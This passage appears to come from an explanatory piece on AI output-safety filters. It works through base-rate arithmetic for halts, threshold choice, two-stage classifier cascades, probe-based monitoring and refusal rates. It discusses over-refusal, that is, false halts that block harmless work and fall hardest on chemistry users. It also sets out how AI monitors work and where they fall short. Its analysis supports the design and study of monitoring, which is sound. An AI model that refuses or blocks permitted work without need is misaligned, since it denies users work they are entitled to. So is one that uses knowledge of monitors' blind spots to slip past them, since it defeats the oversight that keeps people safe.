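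Only 95 of the 1,095 halts are correct, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of harmful outputs, r the share of those that the filter catches and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct halts is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

Catching every harmful output would raise the share of halts that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16%, and lowering that rate to about 0.01% would raise it to half. These rates apply to whole outputs, so a filter that checks every token needs a far lower error rate per check.

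Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the costs. Let a missed harmful output be K times as bad as a false halt. If an output is harmful with probability p, letting it continue has an expected cost of pK and halting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the filter should halt when

p > 1 / (1 + K)

For K = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for K = 100 it is about 1%. At K = 100, the filter in the example is worth having, because the 95 harmful outputs it stops outweigh its 1,000 false halts. But its threshold may still be too low. Suppose the 900 halts with the lowest scores include only 5 harmful outputs. Stopping those 5 would justify up to 500 false halts but requires 895, so the filter should let all 900 continue. The choice of threshold should therefore depend on how many of the outputs scoring close to it are harmful, rather than on the proportion among all halted outputs.

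Developers do loosen their safeguards when false alarms cause too many problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If a cut of that size removed only false halts in the example above, the share of halts that are correct would rise from 9% to 58%. Any correct halts it removed would become new misses.

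False halts affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, so the rate of false halts can be low overall but much higher for chemists.

### A second, slower check

A second, slower filter can check just the outputs that the first one flags. Suppose it confirms 95% of the harmful outputs it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,095 flagged outputs, it halts 90 harmful and 20 harmless ones, so 82% of halts are correct. The two filters together miss 5 more harmful outputs than the first alone, but the second runs on only 0.11% of the traffic.

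This calculation overestimates the share of correct halts if both filters make the same mistakes. Harmless outputs that the first filter wrongly flagged are probably hard for the second to classify too. If the second filter wrongly confirmed 20% of them, only 31% of halts would be correct. The second filter can't catch anything the first one misses, so the first filter's threshold should be low enough to flag nearly all harmful outputs.

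*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces staged screening to a 2001 object detector. The detector's first layer used little computation to reject most of an image, leaving the heavier computation for ambiguous cases. Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and a weighted average of their log-odds determines whether to halt. Averaging helps because the probe and the language model make less similar errors than two separate language models do.

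They compared it with three other designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the test questions:

| Design | Computation relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
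| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| The probe, then the probe and a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the last figure is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries. Even at the rate in the first row, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of that older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

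A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 halts per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at most a fifth of the halts could be correct, even after two checks. The true share of harmful exchanges is unknown, but a provider can privately generate the rest of a random sample of halted texts to see how many halts were correct.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs only after a response is complete, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. A short instruction asks Claude to assess the conversation, and Claude states what kind of harm it may involve and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority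 ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of these flags would be correct. That is far too few for automatic halting, but the flags can help decide which conversations people should review first. The method has already revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

When an agent is about to delete the only copy of a file, the check has to come before the deletion. The agent can pause while the check runs. If 3 of its 100 steps are hard to undo and a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking those three before they run adds one minute to the task.
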